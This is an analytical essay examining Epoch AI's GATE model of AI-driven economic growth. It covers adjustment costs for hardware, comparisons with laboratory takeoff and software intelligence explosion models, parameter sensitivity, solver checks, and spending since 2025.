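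A construction time is still an odd basis for this formula, because the formula contains no waiting period. The planner can pay 460 times the plain price and receive the chips in the same year. In reality, nobody can buy the output of a factory that won't open for two years. Existing factories can add equipment or switch from other products to AI chips, but they can hardly supply more than five times the world's AI hardware at once. GATE might therefore make expansion too easy in the first two years and too expensive once new factories have opened.

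GATE's assumption about how steeply the cost rises has even less support. Epoch cites no measurement for its exponent, which is well above the 2 it uses for ordinary capital. VerWey's data show how long construction takes, but not how much more buyers pay for faster growth. Golub called some of GATE's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. At the ends of Epoch's ranges for the exponent and timescale, $25 trillion would add from 1.9 to 18.6 times the starting stock in the first year (calculation).

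The setting for ordinary capital is based on empirical estimates of cost. Charlotta Groth studied the British economy from 1970 to 2000 and found timescales of about one to three years. Later estimates that Epoch cites range from roughly 0.1 to 10. The default of one year is at the lower end of Groth's range, so it makes expansion somewhat easier than her results suggest.

The investment boom since GATE's release could help researchers estimate the cost of expanding computing hardware, but only if they compare spending with the number of chips it buys. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a June 2026 analysis found that the boom had doubled computing infrastructure's share of US output. That increase in spending could reflect more chips, higher prices or both.

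GATE predicts that doubling hardware spending from $200 billion to $400 billion, from the same starting stock, should increase the computing power added that year by only 26% (calculation). If actual additions came close to doubling while chip efficiency stayed the same, the default cost curve would be far too steep. Even then, faster chip production might not make usable compute grow faster. The *GATE* paper names electricity as another possible limit that its adjustment cost doesn't fully capture.

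## Comparing GATE's takeoff with takeoff inside an AI laboratory

GATE's economy takes years to speed up, but AI could improve much faster than that inside the companies that build it. AI researchers call a period of very rapid change a *takeoff*, and they disagree about how fast it would be partly because they measure the speed of different things. GATE tracks the share of all work that AI can do and the growth of world output, while models centred on an AI laboratory track how much AI speeds up AI research and how long AI takes to get from one level of ability to the next. Events that count as a takeoff in a laboratory model can be practically impossible in GATE.

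### What each model times

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, the source of GATE's approach to automation, measures takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Epoch AI still defines GATE's FLOP gap as the distance from 20% to 100% automation, although automation in GATE starts rising from 10% of tasks. By Davidson's measure, GATE's takeoff lasts about nine years if the planner spends $25 trillion a year on hardware and pays the default adjustment costs (calculation). The comparison is loose because GATE's tasks include physical work.

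The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from software engineering at a single company. Its "Automated Coder" milestone is reached when a company developing advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the group's update for the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. These dates estimate when a takeoff might begin and don't indicate how long it would last. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, tracked takeoff by how many times faster algorithmic progress became with AI's help. AI could reach the coding milestone while still unable to do physical work such as repairing a roof, and without any visible change in world output.

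Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider a narrower case than GATE does: a *software intelligence explosion*, which is rapid AI self-improvement through better algorithms, without much more hardware. Their model starts when a laboratory deploys AI that can fully automate AI research. Its main quantities are the immediate speed-up from those AI researchers, the returns to software research, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to having more researchers work in parallel. GATE has some version of each except the immediate speed-up, because nothing special happens in GATE when AI becomes able to do AI research.

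Davidson's 2023 model covered more of the economy than Davidson and Houlden's, including chip research, growing spending on compute and the effects of partial automation. Davidson and Houlden gave up some of that breadth to model software more carefully. They expect a significant extra acceleration around the time AI overtakes the best humans in broad areas of science and engineering. They call this view intermediate between those of people who doubt that any such explosion will happen and people who expect an extremely fast and sustained one.

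Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up while outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stay fixed. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration* and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which AI capabilities become infinite in finite time. AI might automate all AI research without causing either. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than research effort, progress slows even with no humans involved.

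### A hundredfold improvement in one year

Suppose AI can already do every task and training has finished. Better algorithms then make software 100 times more efficient in one year, while the stock of computing hardware stays the same.

A 100-fold improvement in one year would give a laboratory several years of progress at the recent pace. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that pace, a 100-fold improvement takes almost five years (calculation). Their estimates also imply that it would add about 30 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score (calculation). That is almost twice the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. In a laboratory model, this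 can count as takeoff even if the company sells nothing and uses its computers only to develop the next AI.

In GATE, once training has finished, the only use for compute is to run digital workers. The same hardware now runs 100 times as many of them, and they all go to work at once. If AI already does nearly all the work and ordinary capital doesn't change, output rises by a factor of

$$100^{0.65}\approx 20$$

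which is growth of about 1,900% in a year (calculation). Potlogea and Ho describe a software intelligence explosion as an improvement of several orders of magnitude within a year. They say this is technically possible in GATE, but only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year. By the formula above, growth passes 1,000% when software improves about 40-fold in a year. A tenfold improvement produces growth of about 350% (calculations).

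Potlogea and Ho therefore say that GATE cannot produce a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense, in which AI improves very quickly without economic growth speeding up much. In GATE, better software always means more workers, and the planner has no reason to leave them idle.

The size of the jump depends on who gets the new software and what AI can do with it. These figures are calculated with ordinary capital fixed.

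| Scenario | Output at the end of the year, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|
| All computers get the new software, and AI already does nearly all work | 20 |
| All computers get it, and digital workers start out as numerous as human workers | 13 |
| One laboratory with a tenth of the world's compute gets it and sells all its AI labour | 4.7 |
| All computers get it, but AI can do only half of all tasks and digital workers start out as numerous as human workers | 1.9 |
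| One laboratory gets it and uses all its compute for research, as before | 1 |

GATE gives each advance in algorithms to every computer immediately. A real laboratory might keep its best algorithms secret, and then most of the world's AI labour would not grow. But setting aside some compute for research would not alone prevent the 20-fold rise in output. If half of all compute does ordinary work before and after a 100-fold improvement in algorithms, that half still runs 100 times as many workers. If every computer gets the new software, output would stay level only if the share of compute doing ordinary work fell by 99%.

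The case in which AI can do only half of all tasks may be closest to what laboratory forecasters have in mind, since AI could learn to do AI research long before it can do most physical work. In that case, the tasks left to human workers limit output, and a 100-fold improvement in software less than doubles it. But in GATE, some of the extra effective compute would probably go into training. A 100-fold increase in training compute adds about 30 percentage points to the share of tasks that AI can do (calculation), so the improvement would soon spread to other work, which takeoff in laboratory models doesn't depend on.

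The 20-fold rise also depends on GATE's production function, which puts no limit on how much output extra labour can get from the same machines. If labour and machines were harder to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of GATE's 1 (a setting GATE does not offer), 100 times as much labour would raise output only 2.8-fold, starting from the same weights of 65% on labour and 35% on capital (calculation). That is still extraordinary growth, but far below 1,000%. Potlogea and Ho are right about their own model, but in reality a software intelligence explosion could require much less growth.

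### Turning research labour into dollars

The 100-fold improvement would also be very hard to achieve in GATE, where research progress depends on spending and AI speeds it up only by making the world richer. In a laboratory model, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further.

Whether progress speeds up depends on two opposing effects. Each 1% improvement in software makes further ideas harder to find, which cuts the rate of progress by φ%. It also leads to ε% more research effort, which raises the rate of progress by λε%. Progress accelerates if the gain is larger than the loss, or

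$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\times\varepsilon>1$$

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so ε is 1. Takeoff then depends only on the return to research, λ/φ.

Epoch's evidence on research labour would allow acceleration. *GATE* gets its φ of 0.32 by combining the λ of 0.4 from Stockfish with returns of about 1.25, estimated for several kinds of software. Davidson and Houlden also draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, which appear to come from the same survey. So the difference between the two approaches probably doesn't come from their evidence on research productivity.

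They differ because Epoch then converted labour into dollars, multiplying λ by the factor of 0.35 for rising prices, which lowered it from 0.4 to 0.14. With that factor, doubling the research budget buys only 27% more research (calculation). With φ still at the paper's value of 0.32, the return to research drops from 1.25 to 0.44, too low for progress to accelerate by itself.

The next table shows both effects of a 1% improvement in software. The rows with a research budget assume that research gets a constant share of output and that ordinary capital stays fixed, so a 1% improvement in software raises the budget by 0.65%. The table leaves out the ceiling on software (calculations).

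| Research input | Gain in the rate of progress | Loss as ideas become harder to find | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers on fixed hardware | 0.40% | 0.32% | +0.08% |
| Research budget, with the paper's φ | 0.09% | 0.32% | −0.23% |
| Research budget, with the documentation's φ | 0.09% | 0.11% | −0.02% |

Even for AI researchers, progress after a 100-fold improvement would be only about 45% faster than at the start, before counting the ceiling (calculation). A return just above 1 therefore doesn't produce an explosion within a year unless automating research also gives a large initial boost.

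GATE's ceiling on software would turn even this small acceleration into a slowdown. At the default ceiling of 10<sup>4</sup>, each 1% improvement in software reduces the rate of progress by a further 0.11% from the start. With labour as the research input, software progress in GATE would accelerate at the start only if the ceiling were above about 270,000 (calculations). Epoch allows ceilings far higher than that, so this obstacle comes from an uncertain default.

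The low λ is a more serious obstacle than the ratio of 0.44 suggests. The next calculation uses GATE's starting rate of software progress, the default ceiling and a φ of 0.32 to show what it would take to improve 2025 software 100-fold within a year.

| Research input | λ | Increase over the 2025 level | What this amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers whose numbers grow with software efficiency | 0.4 | 150-fold at the start of the year | 7.6 million researchers |
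| Constant research budget, no price effect | 0.4 | 2,400-fold | $12 trillion |
| Constant research budget, with price effect | 0.14 | 4.7 billion-fold | 200,000 times world output in 2025 |

With the documentation's φ, the last budget would still be about 2,800 times world output (calculation), which no planner could pay. Yet 7.6 million researchers is a small number for an economy that could soon run billions of digital workers.

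There is a reasonable case for the conversion as long as humans do the research. Few people can improve leading AI systems, and when companies compete for them, much of any new money goes to higher salaries. *GATE* defends using total spending as a simplification that avoids tracking human and AI labour separately, and suggests lowering λ to represent human bottlenecks. It also argues that spending becomes a more relevant measure as research depends less on people.

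That last argument works against the price effect, because AI researchers would not be scarce in the way human researchers are. If computing became 1,000 times cheaper by the time of full automation, the hardware for a digital worker on GATE's hardest task would cost $1,000 instead of $1 million (calculation), compared with the $100,000 a year that Epoch assumes for a human researcher. Each software improvement would then make research labour even cheaper. So after full automation, a dollar should buy more and more research, whereas in GATE larger budgets still push prices up.

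But research also needs computers for experiments, and these could stay scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and similar work. If AI researchers multiplied while the number of chips stayed fixed, many of them might have to wait to test their ideas. One attempt to measure how well extra labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive. GATE's price effect might roughly represent this bottleneck, but Epoch did not estimate it for that purpose.

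Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring research effort as spending adjusted for the prices of what laboratories buy. But they found no price index that fits AI research, because the price of computing falls quickly while wages do not. Without such an index, it is hard to say whether 0.35 is too low even for today's laboratories.

GATE's users can remove the price effect by raising λ for software research to 0.4, which is within the permitted range. The $12 trillion budget would then be enough for a software explosion, and it is about half of what the planner spends on AI in the first year of the default run. But if the explosion happened after full automation and every computer received the new software, the economy would still grow about 20-fold, so the software explosion would still come with an economic one.

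### Research or ordinary work

Epoch researchers have argued elsewhere that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work, not research. GATE's figures make this argument appealing. Potlogea and Ho put the world's total pay for labour at about $50 trillion a year. At the start of GATE, research on chips and algorithms costs about $105 billion a year, or about 0.2% of that total (calculation). An AI company that could automate both ordinary work and research would give up a great deal of income if it used its systems only for research.

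But what the world pays researchers today is a poor guide to the value of their work after full automation. If AI does nearly all work, doubling software efficiency raises world output by 57% (calculation). Even a planner who cared only about consumption might therefore put many digital workers into research for a while. GATE can't show how many, because its planner can spend money on research but can't assign digital workers to it. GATE is therefore weak evidence that broad automation is a better use of AI than research.

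Greenblatt's review faulted GATE for ignoring superhuman performance in research and chip production. He also thought that very capable AI might bypass the existing chip supply chain. When he ran the web version of GATE, its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median forecast. He couldn't tell which settings caused the difference, and suspected that no settings would remove it.

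Greenblatt's suspicion seems right about software research. Users can raise λ and the software ceiling, but no setting lets AI workers do research directly or lets a laboratory keep an advance to itself. Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, so he was cautious about what GATE might already include. He also gives no evidence in the review for his own median. The review therefore supports the claim that GATE omits a possible route to fast progress better than it supports any particular speed.

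He also pointed out that GATE doesn't set aside compute for research experiments, although he thought laboratories currently use more compute for research than for training or useful work. If it did, output might rise less, because laboratories could have a good use for compute that GATE sends straight into production. The need for experiments might also stop software from improving 100-fold on fixed hardware.

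Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two views by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Algorithms are often easy to test, so AI might become extremely good at improving them while remaining mediocre at work where data is scarce or success is hard to judge. AI research could then accelerate with little change in economic growth.

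Broad capabilities accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving AI's performance at other work. Cunningham and colleagues add a term to their condition to capture how this benefit changes as algorithms advance. The term is negative if each improvement in algorithms helps broad capabilities less than the one before, and narrow capabilities can then accelerate without broad ones. GATE doesn't distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities, because all its tasks lie on one line.

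Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also think a narrow system might discover something much more widely useful, such as a way for AI to learn from very few examples while people are using it. The economic takeoff could then come some time after the laboratory takeoff. GATE would miss the laboratory takeoff but might still describe the economic one reasonably well.

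GATE includes a loop that laboratory models often leave out, in which extra output pays for more AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop and note that it can work through a single company's revenue as well as through the whole economy. But they leave it out of their numerical estimate, mainly for simplicity and because larger economic loops are slower. An estimate based only on research could therefore miss an acceleration that depends on investment.

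### How close laboratories are to the threshold

To estimate whether AI research is already accelerating by itself, Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback loop into three parts: the return to research, how AI capabilities respond to better algorithms, and how research effort responds to better AI.

They set the return to research at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs appear to have roughly tripled each year. This value is between GATE's 0.44 for dollars and the 1.25 that Epoch uses for labour. They estimate that each 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress therefore becomes self-sustaining if one extra point makes AI research about 15% more productive.

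Nobody has measured that last response directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% a point, well below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost 12-fold gain in productivity (calculation).

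Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, which strengthens the case that the loop is still too weak. But 9% is an average over the whole period. More recent models may have added more per point, and the authors think this response is probably increasing.

The threshold is also very sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of AI development combined. If research inputs only triple while algorithms improve tenfold, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point (calculation), which the engineers' reported gain would meet. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs have recently grown much faster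 than algorithms have improved, the return is lower and the threshold higher. The calculation suggests that laboratories had not reached self-sustaining acceleration, but it can't rule that out with much confidence.

Forecasters also saw a sharp acceleration as possible but unlikely. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a survey in which participants estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records.

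An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose AI development has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step 100 times more efficient would slightly less than double overall efficiency, because the other step would still need as much compute as before (calculation). Cunningham and colleagues call a brief acceleration like this a "growth spurt", and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Part of the process may also be near its limit already. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

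Fixed hardware may limit progress more than either GATE or a simple laboratory model implies. Both multiply physical compute by software efficiency, which assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, better algorithms for the initial training of AI models have multiplied efficiency by about 2.5 a year at the largest scales but by only 1.5 at small ones. In the extreme case they describe, a new algorithm brings no benefit until developers have enough training compute to exploit it. AI researchers might then find years' worth of better algorithms quickly and still have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

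## Changing the assumptions to see which results survive

Users of GATE's interactive version can save a run, change one setting and compare the two sets of curves. In Epoch AI's experience, four settings have affected results most: the training requirement, the FLOP gap, and the returns to research on hardware and on software. These mainly determine how soon AI can do everything and how much it costs to run. Growth after full automation depends much more on whether the economy can keep producing more of every input and whether technology in general improves.

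### Three restraints at once

Potlogea and Ho found the default run, GATE A, implausible and looked for forces that might slow its growth. Their alternative, GATE B, has a research wedge of 10, a planner who thinks there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and workers who can't change tasks. Even with all three changes, the world economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their fastest in the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive around full automation. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI again described explosive growth as possible under uncertainty.

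Three things differ at once in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. A rough calculation suggests that workers' inability to switch tasks could account for most of the difference at 40% automation. If workers can't switch, AI has to automate another 6.4% of all tasks to raise the ceiling on output by 12% in a year, and that requires about 2.7 times as much training compute. If workers could switch, the same progress would raise the ceiling by 21% (calculation).

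Potlogea and Ho had expected the restraints to have a larger effect. They also saw a danger in adding more, because at some point the modeller is forcing the model to give a particular answer.

### What the research wedge does

A company that discovers a better algorithm captures only part of the benefit because competitors can copy it. The company therefore has less reason to pay for research than GATE's planner, who counts everyone's gains. The wedge, written ξ, represents this by dividing research spending. With a wedge of 10, the planner treats $10 billion of research as if it were $1 billion.

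Research in GATE has such steep diminishing returns that a tenfold cut in spending slows progress by only 28% (calculation, with λ at 0.14). The rest of the effect depends on which description of the add-on is right. According to the solver appendix in *GATE*, the planner underestimates the returns to research and commits to a plan on that basis, and the program then simulates the plan with the true returns. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the add-on lowers the true returns as well. If the value of better technology stays the same, the planner spends 31% less on research in both versions, but progress slows by 5% in the appendix's version and by 31% in the documentation's (calculation).

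The published formula doesn't resolve this, because it seems to omit a division by ξ. Taken literally, it would make an extra dollar of research look about seven times *more* productive with a wedge of 10 (calculation). The documentation also describes a wedge of 5 as cutting investment by a fifth, but under the formula it cuts investment *to* a fifth.

After full automation, a wedge delays cheaper computing but doesn't change the limits on chips and software. Progress is 31% slower, so reaching a given point takes about 45% longer, and the wedge has no effect once chips and software reach their limits. This reassuring result depends on the low λ, which changing the wedge alone would not reveal. If λ were 0.4, the same wedge would slow progress by 46% or 78%, depending on the version (calculation).

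### What uncertainty does

The uncertainty add-on gives the planner several possible limits on automation and a probability for each. When AI passes one of those limits, the planner rules it out and revises its plan. In GATE B the only limit below 100% is 30%, so the uncertainty ends once AI can do more than 30% of tasks, at a training total of about 10<sup>29.4</sup> eFLOP (calculation). By the time growth reaches 12%, at 40% automation, the planner already knows that full automation is coming. Uncertainty still affects the economy then, but only because the planner's earlier caution has left it with fewer chips and less advanced AI.

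With more than two possible limits on automation, the documentation and the paper differ on how the planner updates its probabilities. Suppose the planner gives a 50% chance to a limit of half of all tasks, 30% to a limit of 80%, and 20% to full automation. Once AI automates more than half of all tasks, the first limit is ruled out. Epoch AI's worked example in the documentation splits that 50% equally between the other two possibilities, making them 55% and 45%. The formula in *GATE* keeps them in proportion, which gives 60% and 40% (calculation).

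The planner's doubts in this add-on are always mistaken, because GATE sets the true limit to the highest one the planner considers possible. GATE B therefore shows what happens when the planner fears that automation will stop but it doesn't. To simulate a real stop at 80%, a user has to give that limit a probability of 100%. Epoch AI reports that results before the end of automation remain similar if the limit is high enough. In later years, however, a permanent limit of 80% would keep output from ever exceeding about 60 times its level without AI (calculation), and growth would stop once capital had fully caught up.

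### What immobile workers do

In the last of the three add-ons, people in effect can't switch tasks, so those whose task is automated can't move to the tasks that AI can't yet do. The *GATE* paper describes the effect of worker mobility on growth as typically modest. That seems wrong for the years just before full automation, because when AI can do 90% of tasks, immobility lowers the ceiling on output from 45 to 10 times its no-AI level.

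Whether people can move between tasks still matters for a while after full automation. A person doing the hardest task saves the runtime compute used by about 200 composite digital workers, whereas people spread evenly across all tasks each save the compute used by only about ten. But mobility soon becomes unimportant as the digital workforce grows. When the digital workforce is 1,000 times the size of the human one, letting people move raises output by at most 12%, and when it is 10,000 times the size, by about 1% (calculations, with AI trained to 10<sup>36.5</sup> eFLOP).

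### How strongly tasks depend on one another

GATE B leaves one of the most disputed settings, ρ, at its default. This parameter determines how badly a shortage of labour on one task holds back the rest. Users can set it from −0.2 to −5, with more negative values meaning worse bottlenecks. In the table, ordinary capital stays fixed and digital workers are unlimited on every task AI can do. The last column applies when AI can do every task and has been trained to 10<sup>36.5</sup> eFLOP (calculations).

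| ρ | Output ceiling at 50% automation | Output ceiling at 90% automation | Same, with workers unable to move | Hardware for a composite digital worker at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15 times | 7,900 times | 1,800 times | $490 |
| −0.65 (default) | 3.1 times | 45 times | 10 times | $4,800 |
| −1 | 2.5 times | 20 times | 4.5 times | $9,300 |
| −2 | 2.0 times | 9.4 times | 2.1 times | $19,000 |
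| −5 | 1.7 times | 6.0 times | 1.35 times | $33,000 |

At 90% automation, the ceiling on output ranges from 1.35 to 7,900 times its starting level, depending on the assumptions. Potlogea and Ho report that bottlenecks much stricter than the default usually don't prevent a massive acceleration in the first five years. This is believable if workers can move between tasks, since output could still rise sixfold at the strictest setting. If workers can't move, automating 90% of tasks at that setting would raise output by no more than 35%, and automating 99% by no more than 82% (calculation). Nearly all the growth would then come at the very end of automation. GATE therefore allows economies considerably more pessimistic than GATE B.

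Once AI can do every task, no task has to wait for people, and ρ affects growth only through the cost of digital labour. If tasks complement one another more strongly, the planner can't cut back as much on the expensive ones. Changing ρ from its default to −5 makes a composite digital worker about seven times as expensive. At the starting rates of progress in chips and software, computing becomes seven times cheaper in under two and a half years (calculation), so even a permanent change in ρ delays growth only briefly.

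Ben Golub, whose review Epoch AI published, objected more to ρ being constant than to its value. He cited work by Ide and Talamàs (2025) in which the relationship between people and AI changes as AI improves. AI that handles routine work makes an experienced professional more valuable, but a later version may supervise or replace that professional. Golub thought many of GATE's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed a lot across the economy.

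His objection is strong for the period of partial automation. It has less force after full automation, when people supply only a tiny part of the labour. It would matter again if people kept some role that AI couldn't fill, but then automation would not be full in GATE's sense.

### Land, and technology outside AI

The plateau in growth depends on constant returns to scale, which users can change by giving the fixed input *F*, such as land or natural resources, an exponent μ of up to 0.3:

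$$Y=A\,T^{\,0.65-\mu}K^{\,0.35}F^{\,\mu}$$

If μ is 0.1 instead of the default of zero, the exponents on labour and capital add up to 0.9, so multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies output by only 10<sup>0.9</sup>, or about 7.9. Each tenfold expansion cuts output per dollar of capital by about a fifth, and returns gradually fall until further investment is no longer worthwhile.

Growth fades slowly at this setting. Suppose the economy is growing by 30% a year and computing has stopped getting cheaper. Under the planner's rule for returns, growth falls to 15% only after output has risen about 35-fold, which takes around 17 years, and output can rise about 20,000-fold before growth stops. With μ at 0.3, growth halves after a 2.6-fold rise in output and stops after a 16-fold rise. These calculations use continuous rates and assume no adjustment costs.

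Cheaper computing can also make up for scarce land. With μ at 0.1, the cost of a digital worker has to fall by about 5.5% a year to keep growth at 30% (calculation). GATE's chips and software improve much faster than that at the start, so a fixed input of this size would hardly slow the economy until chips and software were close to their limits.

But GATE may make the fixed input too easy to replace. In this formula, enough labour and capital can always compensate for a lack of land. If each unit of output instead required a minimum amount of land or material, output would have a ceiling, however many digital workers there were.

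Improvements in general technology, which GATE leaves out, have the opposite effect. If technology improved by 26% with each tenfold increase in labour and capital, each such increase would multiply output by 12.6, and each dollar of capital would produce more as the economy grew.

| Assumption | Output from ten times the labour and capital | Growth once computing stops getting cheaper |
|---|---|---|
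| Fixed input, μ = 0.3 | 5.0 times | Fades quickly |
| Fixed input, μ = 0.1 | 7.9 times | Fades over decades |
| GATE's default | 10 times | Constant |
| Technology improves 26% with each tenfold expansion | 12.6 times | Keeps accelerating |

In the last row, growth accelerates without limit. If growth starts at 30% a year and rises in proportion to output per dollar of capital, output becomes infinite after about 33 years (calculation, ignoring depreciation). This pattern, called hyperbolic growth, is one reason Epoch held general technology constant. The *GATE* paper explains that improving technology leads to hyperbolic growth under many parameter values, and that the planner's problem becomes very hard to analyse when future consumption has no bound. A realistic version would also need limits on energy, heat and raw materials. Holding technology constant keeps the model workable, but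 it leaves out AI's effect on research in general, which is one of the most discussed routes from AI to growth. The paper says its estimates may be too conservative as a result, and Epoch also says in the *GATE* launch post that it expects faster growth with other technologies included.

Including general technology would not guarantee acceleration, because technology might improve too little to outweigh scarce land if new ideas quickly became harder to find. With the numbers above, the drag from land at μ = 0.1 and a 26% improvement in technology per tenfold expansion cancel out, and the plateau returns. A constant growth rate therefore requires a precise balance, which GATE gets by setting both effects to zero. The prediction that growth will be fast when digital labour becomes cheap is much more robust than the prediction that it will then level off.

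### What GATE leaves out

Adding robots to the model would probably lower growth after full automation, and this change is harder to dismiss than the three add-ons. GATE's digital workers need only computing, which can become far cheaper. If a digital worker also needs a body, the worker can't cost less than the body. By the earlier formula without adjustment costs, growth of 30% requires a composite digital worker to cost no more than about $7,100. If each one needed $7,100 worth of robots that wore out as fast as chips, growth could not exceed 30% even if computing were free (calculation). Robots that build robots might greatly reduce the cost of bodies.

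Laws could matter even more than robots. The *GATE* paper gives lawyers and judges as examples of occupations where regulation might restrict automation. Even if AI could do every task, a law reserving some for people would bring back the ceiling on output. If people kept 1% of tasks, then once capital had caught up, the ceiling would be 119,000 times the level of output without AI, so growth could be fast for decades before the law began to limit it.

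New tasks could raise or lower growth. Golub suggested that people might take part in trials of drugs that AI develops, or do things nobody can yet imagine. If new tasks that only people could do kept appearing, full automation might never arrive. If AI could do the new tasks too, the economy could produce things that GATE's fixed list leaves out.

Potlogea and Ho expect market power to reduce growth, because companies with little competition might supply less AI labour than the planner would. Slow adoption of new technology, which GATE also omits, would reduce growth too. In the simple growth formula, a permanent markup that doubled the price of AI labour would have the same effect on steady growth as doubling the cost of hardware (calculation). At the starting rates of progress, computing would become cheap enough to offset the markup in about a year.

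Golub pointed out that competition to *become* a monopolist could have the opposite effect early on, because companies may invest more than society would want when the winner takes nearly everything. He also questioned the research wedge's assumption that companies do too little AI research. Companies ignore harms to others, such as political instability or the loss of control over weapons, so less research might be better for society. He recommended adding taxes and subsidies to GATE to study such distortions, and considered this the easiest way to extend the work.

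A shortage of training data would delay full automation but have little effect on growth afterwards, at least in GATE, where training ends once more of it would bring no improvement.

Golub was also unsure why more training should make hard tasks cheaper to run. AI companies usually charge the most per token (a word or piece of a word) for their largest models. A larger model may need fewer tokens to solve a problem, but he wanted Epoch to spell out the relationship. The question matters because, in the years just after full automation, the saving from more training cuts the 2025 hardware cost of a composite digital worker from $49 million to $4,800. Without that saving, better chips and software would have to supply the whole 10,000-fold reduction, which would take a little over 11 years at their starting rates of progress (calculation), and longer as progress slowed. GATE's limits easily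 allow a reduction this large, so fast growth would probably still come, but later.

His only real disagreement was with the idea that an economy can accumulate labour. In his view, it accumulates algorithms and specialised machines, which run temporary "workers" as needed. This is a better description, but it doesn't change the equations. According to the paper, a model in which AI labour gradually becomes a better substitute for human labour would probably give similar predictions.

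### Telling a result from a solver error

A change in GATE's curves can also come from the solver, which sometimes fails to find the best plan. In one section of its appendix, the *GATE* paper warns about three settings in particular:

- **Task complementarity, ρ.** Values far below zero make tasks almost impossible to substitute, which can make the calculation unstable. Values just below zero also cause trouble. The paper gives the same explanation for both, but near zero the likelier cause is the exponent 1/ρ, which reaches −100 when ρ is −0.01.
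- **The value of extra consumption, η.** Very high values, or values extremely close to 1, can make welfare respond too sharply or too weakly to a change of plan. The solver then struggles to tell which direction is an improvement.
- **The FLOP gap.** If it is too small, automation comes in jumps. If it is too large, automation can stall.

More extreme settings may stop the solver from reaching an answer at all, in which case the interactive version usually shows a warning.

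Even at the default settings, the solver's choices affect welfare less in the years after full automation. When people are 1,000 times richer, doubling their consumption again adds only 4.5% as much to welfare as the first doubling did. If that happens 30 years into the simulation, discounting reduces the figure to about 1% (calculations). A poor plan for those years therefore lowers total welfare very little, so the solver could easily fail to correct it.

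Epoch built in two checks on the solver. The first solves the problem again with a much simpler plan, which uses one set of decisions for all the years before automation, another for the years of partial automation, and so on. The full solver has far more freedom, so it should always do at least as well. If the simple plan gives higher welfare, the solver is probably stuck on a worse plan. The second check changes how GATE values very high consumption, so that each doubling counts equally and the solver can still detect improvements. If the resulting plan also scores better under the original formula, the original solution was faulty.

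Both checks can expose a bad solution, but neither can prove that it is the best one. Users can also apply Epoch AI's test of changing a setting slightly. For example, someone studying complementarity might first move ρ from −0.65 to −0.66. If this affects growth after full automation as much as moving ρ to −1 does, the difference in growth between −0.65 and −1 is probably solver noise.

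## Checking the projections against what has happened since 2025

GATE's simulation starts in 2025, so its early years can now be compared with events. In the default run, the planner spends about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Actual spending in 2025 was roughly a fiftieth of that, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world growth of 3.4% in 2027. Epoch's researchers never believed either number. Which part of the model was wrong matters more than the miss itself, because some errors would only delay full automation, while others would also change growth afterwards.

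### Investment and growth so far

Potlogea and Ho put the planner's AI investment in 2025 at 24% of world output. The launch post for *GATE*, three months earlier, put it at 20%, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch called that figure unrealistic in the same post and attributed it partly to the model's lack of robots.

Real investors have been far more cautious, although their spending is growing very fast. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had more than $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That implies about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly $450 billion a year (calculation). With SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, the total for 2026 could reach $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

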